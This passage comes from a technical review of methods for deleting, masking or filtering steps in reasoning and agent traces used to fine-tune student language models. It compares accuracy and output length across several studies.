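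A low PIR score may mean only that a later step already reveals the answer. Most traces state the answer near the end, and a model that can see "So she pays £31" can copy the 31 whatever happened earlier. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) showed how little the answer can depend on the rest of the trace. They let a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model finish its trace, removed the middle three-quarters, and had the model write its answer from what was left. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 65.78% to 65.76%.

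PIR also isn't designed to remove mistakes. In the pen trace, "36 − 5 = 29" is forward reasoning, so PIR has to leave it in. PIR could cut the check that corrects the subtraction, though that check contains the correct result, 31, and might score high enough to be kept.

Pru-CoT, by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pru-CoT*, scores all the steps together, using the student itself. It splits the trace at blank lines, which gives 76 steps on average, and assigns each step $t$ an importance weight $w_t$ between 0 and 1. The weight blends every token of the step with a full stop:

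$$\tilde{e}_{t,k}=w_t\,e_{t,k}+(1-w_t)\,n$$

In this equation, $e_{t,k}$ is the embedding of the step's $k$-th token, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and $n$ is the embedding of the filler token. At $w_t=1$ the student receives the step as written, and at $w_t=0$ it receives only filler. Gradient descent adjusts the importance weights to maximize the probability of the teacher's solution, while the student's parameters stay fixed. All weights start at 0.5, and a step whose weight ends below 0.5 becomes a candidate for deletion. Because the target is a full written solution rather than a bare answer, copying a number from the last step helps less than it does with PIR.

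A small prompted model then reviews the candidates for deletion. It can see the other steps but cannot delete them. In one trace, the problem is to find how many matches a knockout tennis tournament with n players needs. An early step that tries two, three and four players received a weight of zero, but the model kept it because a later step begins by testing "another example". Like SLIM's dependence test, this check protects text that the rest of the trace relies on, although here the only link is a phrase. Pru-CoT removed 23.8% of the steps for a 7-billion-parameter student.

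### Editing the student's own traces

Distilled reasoning pruning (DRP) gives the judge more freedom. In *DRP*, Jiang, Li and Ferraro (2026) had the student write long traces for maths problems, then had GPT-4o edit them. They call GPT-4o the teacher, but here it acts as a judge and editor, since the student writes the original reasoning. GPT-4o divides the trace so that each step uses one mathematical skill, such as division or interpreting a quantity. It keeps, deletes or shortens each step, or merges it with its neighbours. It then joins the results into continuous text in the student's tone, and may also revise the final answer.

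In one DRP example, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the problem is to find how long she will take to read 120 pages. GPT-4o splits the student's solution into seven steps. It keeps the first, shortens three, and deletes the other three because the shortened steps now include their results. The student then trains on the edited solution. Because DRP combines deletion with rewriting, its results can't separate the effects of the two.

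### Effects on accuracy and length

The table gives simple averages over each study's own benchmarks, so its rows are not comparable. The second figure in each pair is for the student trained on the edited traces.

| Study | Method | Student | Accuracy (%) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | DRP | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77.9 / 79.9 | 4,231 / 2,583 |
| Jiang and colleagues | DRP | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.2 / 66.6 | 5,430 / 3,159 |
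| Xiao and colleagues | PIR on s1K | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 59.8 / 62.3 | 5,120 / 3,666 |
| Xiao and colleagues | PIR on LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.9 / 76.1 | 8,395 / 7,597 |
| Liu and colleagues | Pru-CoT | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.5 / 65.3 | 5,227 / 4,871 |
| Liu and colleagues | Pru-CoT | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 / 48.1 | 5,409 / 4,894 |

DRP and PIR use different kinds of baseline. For DRP, the baseline is the student before this fine-tuning, so the gains include whatever it would have learned from training on its own unedited traces. That matters most for the smaller student, whose accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 70.7% to 83.4%. For PIR, the baselines had been trained on the original traces, but Xiao and colleagues downloaded these published models instead of retraining them alongside the PIR versions.

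Pru-CoT has the cleanest baseline, the same student trained on the same 2,051 traces without deletions. However, the test cut off every output at about 8,000 tokens. The baseline averaged 6,956 tokens on problems from the AIME, a hard American school maths competition, so many of its attempts must have been cut off. Under such a limit, shorter reasoning raises scores even if the reasoning itself is no better. With 10,000 training samples, the gain for the 7-billion-parameter student grew to 6.3 points, while a newer student, Qwen3-8B, gained only one point from the smaller set.

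Deleting steps can shorten a student model's outputs far more than it shortens the training data. PIR removed only about 4% of the tokens in s1K, yet the student's outputs became 28% shorter on average. The student seems to learn to check less in general from a fairly small change in its examples.

Small students benefit less reliably. Pru-CoT slightly lowered the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter student. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, PIR made a 3-billion-parameter student's outputs 11% longer on problems from the AMC, an easier competition, and slightly lowered its accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspect that small models lack the capacity to handle compressed reasoning. A similar explanation is that weak students, unlike capable ones, lack the knowledge to fill in missing steps.

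### Which steps a trace can lose

*Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares pruning verification steps, pruning the main reasoning, and pruning both together. Its method, Prune-on-Logic, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to separate reasoning steps from connecting phrases and draw a graph of which steps depend on which. A step qualifies for deletion only if it has exactly one predecessor and one successor. The student model, before fine-tuning, then scores each qualifying step by how much its removal raises the perplexity of the surrounding text.

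The clearest results come from the extreme settings, which removed everything of one kind. Both students had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 traces and then trained further on a public set of about 17,000 samples. The accuracies are averages over five benchmarks.

| Removed from the traces | Llama-8B accuracy (%) | Llama-8B tokens | Qwen-7B accuracy (%) | Qwen-7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
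| Nothing | 57.7 | 4,556 | 57.0 | 4,344 |
| All verification steps | 62.9 | 4,295 | 63.0 | 3,931 |
| All connecting phrases within verification | 31.8 | 4,363 | 30.4 | 4,301 |
| All main reasoning steps | 38.1 | 1,682 | 41.5 | 777 |
| All steps | 10.4 | 475 | 18.1 | 462 |

Removing the main reasoning severely hurt performance, as one would expect. The gain from removing verification is less secure than it looks, because more than half of the Llama student's improvement comes from AMC23, where its score rose from 65% to 80% by solving six more of the 40 problems.

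I would not read the collapse after removing connecting phrases as proof that the phrases carry the reasoning.

The Llama student still solved 81.3% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, but its score on GSM8K's grade-school problems fell from 80.4% to 32.0%, and its score on AMC23 fell to 2.5%. A model that can solve competition problems should also be able to solve grade-school ones. A change in answer format that the automatic grader failed to recognise would explain these scores better than a loss of reasoning ability.

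DRP also suggests, though less strongly, that connecting phrases matter. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their procedure with one sentence per step, GPT-4o often cut phrases such as "let me think again". The resulting student scored 89.2% on MATH500, compared with 93.0% when each step covered one skill, and wrote longer outputs on most of the benchmarks. Splitting a trace into smaller steps gives a judge more to cut, but those steps may make sense only together.

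Verification that confirms a correct result is usually safe to remove because it repeats something the trace already contains, but verification that finds a mistake often supplies a value that the rest of the trace needs. In the pen trace, only the correction calculates 36 − 5 = 31. If a developer deleted both the false subtraction and its correction, the trace would jump from a cost of £36 to a payment of £31, much like the miracle steps that outcome filtering lets through.

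Xiao and colleagues tested the value of these types by starting with forward reasoning alone and adding back one other type at a time. Error correction gave the best balance of accuracy and length. Accuracy on AIME was highest when they deleted 20% to 30% of the non-forward steps, and it declined with heavier cuts. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that removing all verification helped. Differences between the student models may explain it. Zhao and colleagues' models had already learned to check their work, and their outputs shrank by only 6% to 10% after training on traces without verification. Xiao and colleagues started from an ordinary instruction-following model, which had to learn to do this from the traces themselves.

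A method that treats all backtracking as waste also removes every example of recovering from a mistake, and a benchmark average might hide the harm. Student models make mistakes of their own, and to recover they have to detect the mistake, abandon the approach and return to an earlier point. SLIM preserves some of this behaviour because it keeps failed attempts that end with a useful conclusion, such as an explanation of why the method doesn't work.

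### Cutting the middle without a judge

When deleting steps improves a student model, the judge may have chosen the right steps, or shorter traces may be easier to learn from. Hwang and colleagues' main method is a useful control because it uses no judge. They split each s1K-1.1 trace at blank lines and kept only the first 100 and last 100 steps. The average trace had 234 steps, and the cut removed about 20% of all tokens. They compared training on these shortened traces with training on the same data shortened in several other ways.

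| Training traces | 32B student (%) | 8B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 73.51 | 63.91 |
| First 100 and last 100 steps | 75.19 | 64.48 |
| First 200 steps | 73.67 | 60.99 |
| Last 200 steps | 71.83 | 56.98 |
| 200 steps chosen at random | 70.92 | 58.20 |
| Steps with similar wording to recent ones removed | 73.92 | 59.94 |
| Rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.08 | 48.45 |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.55 | 44.06 |

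The scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the larger student, most of the differences between the deletion methods come from AIME, which has 30 problems. Hwang and colleagues ran each problem three times. Full traces gave 58 correct answers out of 90, endpoint-only training gave 62 and random selection gave 51. Endpoints therefore beat full traces by four answers, a lead that could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated. But endpoint-only training also beat full traces by one to two points with 8-billion and 4-billion-parameter students on a larger dataset of 100,000 samples. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, the average didn't change.

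Random selection did worse than full traces in all four comparisons, so shortening alone is not enough. But part of the harm may come from breaks in the text rather than from the loss of any important step. If a developer keeps 200 steps of a 300-step trace, choosing them at random leaves about 67 separate gaps on average, while keeping the beginning and end leaves one.

The deleted middles contained more than padding. Hwang and colleagues had three models label steps from 30 long s1K-1.1 traces, and in the middle sections 54% of the steps were deduction, 14% backtracking and 9% verification. Endpoint-only training therefore deletes mostly the kind of step that PIR preserves. It avoids serious harm partly because it removes only a fifth of the text, whereas Zhao and colleagues' most harmful setting removed all of the main reasoning. Much of the deduction in the middle may also belong to attempts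 that the teacher later abandoned, although the labels can't show which steps were redundant.

Rewriting did worst by a wide margin. Claude rewrote ten steps at a time, with three more on each side for context, and tried to halve their length while preserving the logic. The 32-billion-parameter student's AIME accuracy then fell from 64.4% to 33.3%. Halving the text removes far more than the 20% that the endpoint method cut, so this isn't a fair comparison of rewriting and deletion. Hwang and colleagues suggest that rewriting disrupts the wording and structure of the original reasoning.

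Liu and colleagues found a smaller loss when they let their reviewing model rewrite steps as well as keep or delete them. The student's average fell from 65.3% to 63.9%, though its AMC score rose while its AIME score fell. DRP, which also rewrites, reported gains. Its students had written the original traces, and the edited text stayed closer to their usual style than GPT-4o's own solutions did. Students trained on those solutions did worse on all four benchmarks than students trained on DRP's edits. Rewriting can evidently work, but it lacks deletion's main safeguard, that every remaining word comes from the original trace.

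### How much the judge's choice contributes

Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that judges should be compared with a fixed rule about position, as well as with full traces. A student may do better on pruned traces than on full ones without benefiting from the judge's choices, since a fixed rule can produce a similar gain. However, their comparison doesn't show that judges choose badly, because no condition has a judge pick steps to delete, and the two model-based conditions in the table test rewriting.

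PIR comes closest to the missing test. Xiao and colleagues built a version of s1K by deleting verification, second-method and error-correction steps at random, and matched its total number of training tokens to that of the PIR version.

| Deletions from s1K | AIME (%) | AMC (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | AIME tokens | GPQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 80.9 | 60.7 | 6,646 | 4,172 |
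| Random, within the three types | 36.7 | 81.3 | 58.1 | 4,807 | 3,837 |
| Lowest PIR scores, within the three types | 42.1 | 83.1 | 61.6 | 4,716 | 2,472 |

On AIME, random deletion shortened the outputs almost as much as PIR did but did not improve accuracy, so the choice of steps does seem to matter, at least for accuracy. But in both versions, Claude's labels determined which steps were eligible for deletion. The difference between them comes from the perplexity score, which is calculated from a model's predictions rather than from a judgment it is prompted to give.

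Pru-CoT supports the same conclusion. Its 7-billion-parameter student averaged 60.5% with no steps deleted and 60.6% when a prompted model alone chose which steps to delete. Using only the learned importance weights raised the average to 64.2%, and using the weights to nominate steps and the model to confirm them raised it to 65.3%. The prompted model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weak judge by current standards, so a stronger one might have helped more on its own.

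A stronger judge doesn't guarantee better cuts, though. When Liu and colleagues replaced their small reviewer with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, the student's accuracy fell. They suspect that the larger model deleted steps that it could infer but the student couldn't. Jiang and colleagues tried four editors for DRP, and the one with the highest maths scores, DeepSeek-V3, did about as well as GPT-4o. Training on traces edited by the weakest, an older ChatGPT model, lowered the student's MATH500 accuracy from 92.4% to 88.1%. A judge should delete only steps that the student can work out for itself, and neither maths ability nor agreement with human labels measures how well it can pick them out.

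SLIM and DRP rely most heavily on a judge's opinion. Neither study compares its deletions with random ones, or with a single cut of the same length from the middle of each trace, which takes almost no compute.

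## Keeping bad steps in view without training on them

Deleting a step can leave later text referring to something missing. Step masking avoids this by keeping the whole trace and changing only which parts the student learns to predict. The most careful test of step masking so far is Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, which Slinko and colleagues designed to train software agents on failed runs that would otherwise be discarded.

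### The weighted loss

The method gives each step a weight in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_W(\theta)=-\sum_i\sum_t w_{i,t}\sum_j\log p_\theta\left(a_{i,t,j}\mid h_{i,t},\;a_{i,t,1},\dots,a_{i,t,j-1}\right)$$

Here $a_{i,t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the agent's action at step $t$ of run $i$. The history $h_{i,t}$ contains the instructions, the task, and all earlier actions and computer responses. A step has a weight of 0 if it is in a failed run and the judge labels it harmful. Every other step has a weight of 1.

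Suppose an agent edits the wrong file at step 7, sees a test fail, and undoes the edit at step 8. If step 7 has a loss weight of 0, the student isn't trained to make that edit. But the edit and the failed test are still in the history for step 8, so training raises the probability of undoing the edit in that situation.

A zero weight doesn't penalise the bad edit, though, or show the student what to do instead. The student has no target at step 7, so its behaviour there depends on its earlier training and on what it learns from other samples.

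The student can learn to recover from mistakes only if the trace contains a recovery. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Failed runs can include small recoveries, such as fixing a malformed command, but they also include long stretches where the agent builds on an error it hasn't noticed. If the judge passes those steps, the student learns to build on unnoticed errors too.

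### The software-repair experiment

Slinko and colleagues sampled 5,000 resolved and 5,000 unresolved runs from SWE-smith, an existing public dataset, and used them to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The judge, which wasn't shown how each run had ended, labelled 7.1% of steps harmful in the unresolved runs and 4.1% in the resolved ones. The researchers then tested each trained model seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

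| Training runs | Steps masked in | Issues resolved (%) | Resolved at least once in seven tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.0 ± 1.3 | – |
| 5,000 resolved | – | 30.9 ± 1.1 | 45.8 |
| 5,000 resolved and 5,000 unresolved | Neither half | 28.5 ± 1.7 | 43.8 |
| 5,000 resolved and 5,000 unresolved | Unresolved half | 32.2 ± 0.9 | 45.8 |
| 5,000 resolved and 5,000 unresolved | Both halves | 29.4 ± 1.6 | 41.2 |
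| 5,000 unresolved | – | 28.5 ± 1.1 | 42.3 |
| 5,000 unresolved | All runs | 29.7 ± 1.1 | 43.2 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across evaluations. The last two rows combine several training runs, and the score for the untrained model comes from an earlier paper that used the same agent framework.

Masking the unresolved half beat training on everything by 3.7 points and outcome filtering by 1.3. Both gains are small compared with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Training on failed runs alone, with nothing masked, raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%, within 2.4 points of training on successful runs alone. The student probably gained mostly basic agent skills, such as using the tools correctly and working through a repository in a sensible order, which it can learn almost as well from failed runs as from successful ones.

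The student resolved issues more consistently with masking than with outcome filtering, but the share of issues it resolved at least once in seven tries was 45.8% with either method.

### How much of the gain comes from masking

The masked training set has twice as many runs as the outcome-filtered one, so some of the 1.3-point gain could come from the extra data. The public dataset contains nearly 10,000 resolved runs, enough for a comparison with almost twice as many successes, but Slinko and colleagues didn't report one.

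Two other comparisons each use the same runs and change only the mask. Masking the unresolved half raised the score by 3.7 points when the training set included both halves, and by about 1.1 when it included only the unresolved half. This is odd, because adding 5,000 unmasked successes should weaken the mask's effect rather than triple it. One or both of the scores from the combined set may be partly luck.

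The measured noise is large enough for that. Two evaluations of the same model can differ by up to 4.8 points. Averaging over seven evaluations removes most of this variation, but the averaged scores of two models trained with different random seeds can still differ by 1.1 points.

Slinko and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the 1.3-point gain over outcome filtering with a bootstrap, which resamples the results many times to see how much the gain varies. The 95% confidence interval was 0.4 to 2.3 points. Variation between evaluations alone would produce an interval about that wide, so it probably leaves out the effect of the training seed. They seem to have trained each main condition only once, and changing the seed can make a difference of nearly 1.3 points.

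The unresolved runs give a better test because Slinko and colleagues repeated the training. Three students trained without masking scored 28.8%, 27.7% and 29.1%, and two trained with masking scored 29.8% and 29.5%. The bootstrap interval for the difference is 0.4 to 1.8 points. Both masked students scored higher than all three unmasked ones, which would happen one time in ten if masking made no difference. The most likely effect is a gain of about one point, or five or six of the 500 issues, but it could still be zero.

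A gain this small isn't surprising given that the judge misses most harmful steps. A better judge might produce a larger one.

The drop from 32.2% to 29.4% when both halves are masked is harder to explain, because the extra mask covers only 4.1% of the steps in the resolved runs. Resolved runs presumably contain fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the judge's flags there may be false alarms. The judge looks for the shortest solution, so it may also reject a detour that revealed an important clue, and masking that step removes an example of exploration that worked. The student trained this way resolved 41.2% of issues at least once, the lowest share, which would fit a loss of useful exploration.

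The drop could also be noise, but if chance can move a score by 2.8 points, the 32.2% result is no more reliable than the 29.4% one. If the drop is real, developers should mask steps only in failed runs. Masking the same number of randomly chosen steps in the resolved runs would help show whether it is real, but Slinko and colleagues didn't try this.

### Error messages in place of a judge

Some of a software agent's mistakes produce error messages, so a developer can mask them without a judge. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses regular expressions, which are fixed text patterns, to find error messages in the computer's responses, and masks the action that caused each error. It exempts errors that come from reproducing a bug or running a test file. A script written to reproduce a bug is supposed to fail, so without this exemption the rule would mask some of the agent's most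 useful steps.

They trained two students on about 18,100 runs and tested each with and without masking. They also tested each with and without a curriculum that starts with the shorter runs and adds longer ones later.

| Student | Curriculum | No masking (%) | Masking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 50.4 | 52.6 |

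The benchmark is again SWE-bench Verified. Both students in each row trained on the same runs, so extra data can't explain the gains of 2.0 to 3.0 points. Every score is a multiple of 0.2, which is what a single pass over 500 issues would give, and Slinko and colleagues' measurements show that a single pass is very noisy, so no one row is convincing. But masking helped in all four rows, which would happen by chance only one time in sixteen if it were equally likely to help or hurt in each.

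Most of these runs had passed all their tests, and masking steps in them helped. In Slinko and colleagues' experiment, however, masking the resolved half seemed to hurt. This may be because the two methods choose steps differently. An error message is good evidence that a command was malformed, but a judge is often wrong when it labels a step harmful.

The rule misses any mistake that produces no error message, such as a valid edit to the wrong function. In Rahman and colleagues' data, invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. Error messages are therefore more useful for finding the consequences of those errors than the errors themselves. Prompted judges can in principle find the original errors, but the best of six frontier models located the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs.

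Tao and colleagues credit masking with reducing wrong fixes and misplaced edits. Their evidence is a breakdown of how failures changed over four rounds of training, which doesn't compare students trained with and without masking.

*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that analyse satellite images. It masks the faulty action but keeps the error message in view and trains on the recovery. The teacher had hints to help it recover, but the method removes them from the student's training text.

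### Making sure a recovery follows

A developer can also add corrections to a trace instead of relying on the agent to correct itself. STeP, the method in Chen, Xu and colleagues' *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), does this while the agent is working. The agent is a LLaMA2-7B model already trained on half of a set of expert runs. A larger model, Qwen1.5-110B, reviews each action and the response to it. When the larger model judges an action wrong, it writes a first-person reflection and takes the correct action itself, and the run continues.

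The researchers removed runs with many errors and kept only those that ended in success and contained such a correction, which left 708 runs. They then trained a fresh copy of LLaMA2-7B on these runs and the original half of the expert data, with the wrong actions masked.

The tests simulate online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and science experiments (SciWorld). "Familiar" tasks resemble the training tasks and "new" ones don't. Scores are average rewards between 0 and 1.

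| Test | Expert runs only | Plus corrected runs, no mask | Plus corrected runs, errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.555 | 0.595 | 0.618 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 0.702 | 0.816 | 0.716 |
| ALFWorld, new | 0.667 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| SciWorld, familiar | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.664 |
| SciWorld, new | 0.541 | 0.576 | 0.660 |
| Average | 0.624 | 0.665 | 0.675 |

The last average is calculated from the five scores; the published figure is 0.672. Adding the corrected runs raised the average by 0.041, and masking the errors raised it by only another 0.010. That small second gain combines large effects in opposite directions. Masking raised the score by 0.084 on new science tasks and lowered it by 0.100 on familiar household tasks (ALFWorld). Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld tolerates wrong actions, so a student that had learned from such actions could explore more widely.

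More recently, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) also found that examples of recovery are valuable. It fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model that operates a computer on 8,577 recoveries from errors, and a second copy on an equal number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows. Even on tasks that began with no error to repair, the model trained on recoveries solved 24.5% within three tries, compared with 13.8% for the other. Recovery examples may help on these tasks because the model makes similar mistakes when it works alone.

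*Agentic-R1* (Du, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) masks whole failed attempts instead of single actions. The researchers used two teachers for hard maths problems: an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that writes and runs code, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text. They chose at random which teacher's solution came first. If the first solution was wrong and the second was right, they joined the two with a sentence announcing a change of method, and masked everything before that sentence. They also masked code that raised an error. Failed first attempts appear in 1,393 of the 2,678 training samples, so this mask covers far more text than Slinko and colleagues' does.

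Much of the masked text may be correct, because the answer check rejects the first attempt as a whole. It also rejects attempts that exceeded a randomly chosen length limit, even if they contain no error. The second teacher solves the problem from scratch, without seeing the first attempt. The student therefore learns to give up on a method and try another, but not to find and fix the faulty step.

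Training on the joined solutions, rather than on each teacher's solutions separately, raised accuracy from 50.8% to 82.2% on AMC problems and from 34.0% to 40.7% on AIME. Du and colleagues didn't train a student with the failed attempts left unmasked, so we can't tell from these gains whether masking them helped.

### Weights between zero and one

Slinko and colleagues' loss accepts any weight, but they tested only 0 and 1 and left the values in between to future work. An idealised case shows what such a weight would do. Suppose that in one recurring situation the teacher takes a good action $n_g$ times and a bad one $n_b$ times, and the bad actions have weight $w$. A student that minimises the loss perfectly will take the bad action with probability

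$$p(\text{bad})=\frac{w\,n_b}{n_g+w\,n_b}$$

Giving bad actions a partial weight makes them less likely but doesn't eliminate them. With six good actions and four bad ones, the probability of a bad action is 40% at a weight of 1, 25% at 0.5, and zero at 0.

Reducing the weight of flagged steps instead of masking them could be useful when the judge is unreliable. About 40% of the steps that Slinko and colleagues' judge flagged as harmful were not harmful by the hand labels. Masking removes all of these as training targets, whereas a weight of 0.4 would roughly match the chance that a flagged step is not harmful. But the steps that are harmful would also keep 40% of their influence.

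Weights can also reflect how much a step matters, whether or not it is correct. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphOPD*, use them in on-policy distillation, where the student attempts tasks itself and a teacher model guides it at every step. Here the teacher is a recent frozen copy of the student, and reinforcement learning runs alongside. Each step has a score $A_t$ that combines two quantities. One is how far the student and teacher disagree about the action. The other is how much the step draws on what earlier steps achieved, such as putting down an object that the agent had to find and pick up first. The weight is

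$$m_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(A_t-\mu)/s}}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that run. An average step has a weight of 0.5. A step one standard deviation above average has a weight of 0.73, and one that far below has a weight of 0.27.

Lin and colleagues ran the kind of control that the masking studies lack, keeping the same weights but shuffling them among the steps. Across three model sizes and three benchmarks, shuffling lowered the score by 2.8 to 6.2 points, so it matters which steps have the high weights. The shuffled scores come from single training runs, while the scores for the full method are averages of three, but shuffling lowered the score in all nine comparisons.

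Choosing steps by an obvious measure can be worse than choosing at random. When Lin and colleagues trained on only the steps where student and teacher disagreed most, success on ALFWorld was 1.5 to 3.2 points lower than when they trained on random steps. Their results don't show that graded weights would improve ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, because their student learned from its own runs and they didn't compare their graded weights with a mask of zeros and ones.

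### Mathematical traces

Masking is harder to apply to plain maths because no computer reports an error. A correction appears only if the teacher model detects the mistake, as it does in the pen trace.

If the teacher doesn't correct the error, later steps may use the wrong figure, for example by calculating Maya's change from the false £29. A judge that rejects only the original error leaves those steps as training targets, so the student learns to build on a mistake. To prevent this, the developer would have to mask every step that depends on the error, along with the final answer.

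Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran the cleanest test of masking in maths. They wrote a program to generate school-style word problems with step-by-step solutions and insert errors at a chosen rate. Each error was an attempt to calculate a quantity before its inputs were known, and a marker straight after it showed that the solution was going back. Because the program inserted the errors, the researchers knew exactly which tokens to mask. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text.

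| Chance of an error at each step | No mask (%) | Errors masked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | – |
| 10% | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 20% | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 97.7 |

Including corrected errors in the training data improved accuracy, but masking the errors made almost no further difference to accuracy. Masking did reduce backtracking. At the 50% error rate, a model trained without masking backtracked two to four times per problem on average, and a model trained with masking did so less often.

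The models didn't copy the errors because the errors were random. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones. At a 50% error rate, each correct continuation appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation is still right. Real teachers often repeat the same mistake, which can make a wrong continuation the most likely one. In that case, masking may matter much more.

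Ye and colleagues also tried adding the skill after training on error-free data, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights. Accuracy barely improved, with or without masking. Full fine-tuning worked, but needed about as much data as training from scratch. Current student models have usually been trained on many corrections before fine-tuning starts, so they may learn the skill more easily.

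Evidence from realistic maths traces is less direct. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a student model attempt each of 3,000 hard problems eight times. They cut each failed attempt halfway through, had the student continue from there five times, and used an answer check, not a judge, to keep the continuations that reached the correct answer. The student then trained on those continuations, with the first half of the failed attempt in context but masked from the loss.

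Recovery training produced higher scores than outcome filtering on all seven benchmarks when both methods used 6,000 samples. This held for a 7-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter student, with an average gain of 1.4 points for each. On AIME 2025, the smaller student scored 37.5% after recovery training and 34.7% after outcome filtering.

The masked half may contain no mistake, since the attempt could have gone wrong later. The recovery samples also come only from problems the student failed at least once, while an outcome-filtered set includes easy problems the student solved every time. Harder training problems could account for some of the gain.

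Chen, Gao and colleagues report that outcome filtering's score on AIME 2025 fell from 35.3% to 30.0% when the training data grew from 8,000 to 10,000 samples. Recovery training kept improving at that size only with a second round of data, made from attempts that had failed again after the first restart. With first-round recoveries alone, its score fell slightly more than outcome filtering's, from 40.0% to 33.3%.

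Neither maths study uses a judge to choose which steps to mask, and only Ye and colleagues compare training with errors masked to training with them unmasked. A direct test would take long traces from a model such as DeepSeek-R1 and train a student with the steps that a judge rejects masked. It would then compare that student with two others trained on the same traces, one with no steps masked and one with an equal number of random steps masked.

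## Keeping or dropping whole samples

Step deletion and step masking both depend on a judge finding the exact step that went wrong, which judges often fail to do. Sample filtering needs less precision, because the developer still drops the right sample if the judge flags the step next to the real mistake. However, the developer also loses the good steps in rejected samples and trains on the bad steps in accepted ones.

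### From scores to a decision

The simplest rule is to keep every sample whose overall score meets a threshold. For example, the judge rates each sample from 1 to 10, and the developer keeps those that score at least 7. A single score lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a fluent, well-organised trace with a gap in its logic may still pass.

To prevent that, a developer can set a minimum for every criterion, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *LegalOne* for a family of Chinese legal models. A general-purpose language model gave each sample six scores from 1 to 10, for the quality of the reasoning, its consistency, its agreement with the answer, conciseness, language, and overall value as teaching material. The researchers dropped every sample with any score below 7. A sample with scores of 9, 9, 9, 6, 9 and 8 averages 8.3, but this rule rejects it because it scored 6 for conciseness.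 The developers of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese language model, were stricter and kept only samples with full marks on all five of their criteria.

Setting a minimum score for every criterion can reject many sound samples. If the minimum is full marks, and a sound sample has an independent 90% chance of getting them on each of five criteria, it passes all five only 59% of the time. Scores for the same sample usually rise and fall together, so the loss is probably smaller, but adding a criterion can only reduce the number of samples that pass.

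Using the minimum score also means that a low score on any one criterion can reject a sample, even if the judge is bad at assessing that criterion. Li and colleagues argue that even the best general-purpose models are unreliable on legal facts and on which laws apply, so their teacher worked with retrieved statutes and with procedures written by legal professionals. Another model then rewrote the traces to remove references to this material. The judge, which is also a general-purpose model, scored the rewritten text. Its verdicts on consistency and conciseness are probably more reliable than its verdicts on the law.

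These filters can remove much of the data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for maths and web search, reports keeping 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 candidate reasoning samples, or 58%, after checks on their structure, answers and reasoning.

When the judge scores steps, the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. One option is an average weighted by length. If step $k$ has $n_k$ tokens and a score of $s_k$, the score for the trace is

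$$S=\frac{\sum_k n_k s_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Weighting each step's score by its length keeps ten one-line remarks from counting for more than one long derivation. But the weighted average can hide a fatal mistake if the mistake is short. If every step scores 1 except for a 20-token error that scores 0, an 8,000-token trace still averages 0.9975, and no practical threshold would reject it. Requiring every step to pass, as Do and colleagues did for their selected set, avoids this problem but creates others.

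If the developer has several traces for each problem, the judge can pick the best one instead of applying a cutoff. Every problem then stays in the training set. Because the judge only compares traces for the same problem, scoring hard problems harshly doesn't affect which trace it picks. However, generating the extra traces takes more compute, and the best of several bad traces may still be bad.

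### The cost of requiring every step to pass

Suppose again that a judge wrongly flags 2% of good steps, each independently of the others. The probability that a flawless trace of 40 steps survives is

$$0.98^{40}\approx 0.45$$

The developer therefore loses 55% of the flawless traces. Step deletion with the same judge would lose only 2% of the good steps.

The loss depends heavily on how the developer divides the trace. A flawless trace would survive 0.9% of the time if it had 234 steps, the average Hwang and colleagues got by splitting at blank lines. It would survive 72% of the time if it had 16 sections, the average for He and colleagues. The judge might wrongly flag sections more often than paragraphs, because a section contains more that it could flag. But it would have to wrongly flag about a quarter of the good sections to reject as many flawless traces as in the 234-step case.

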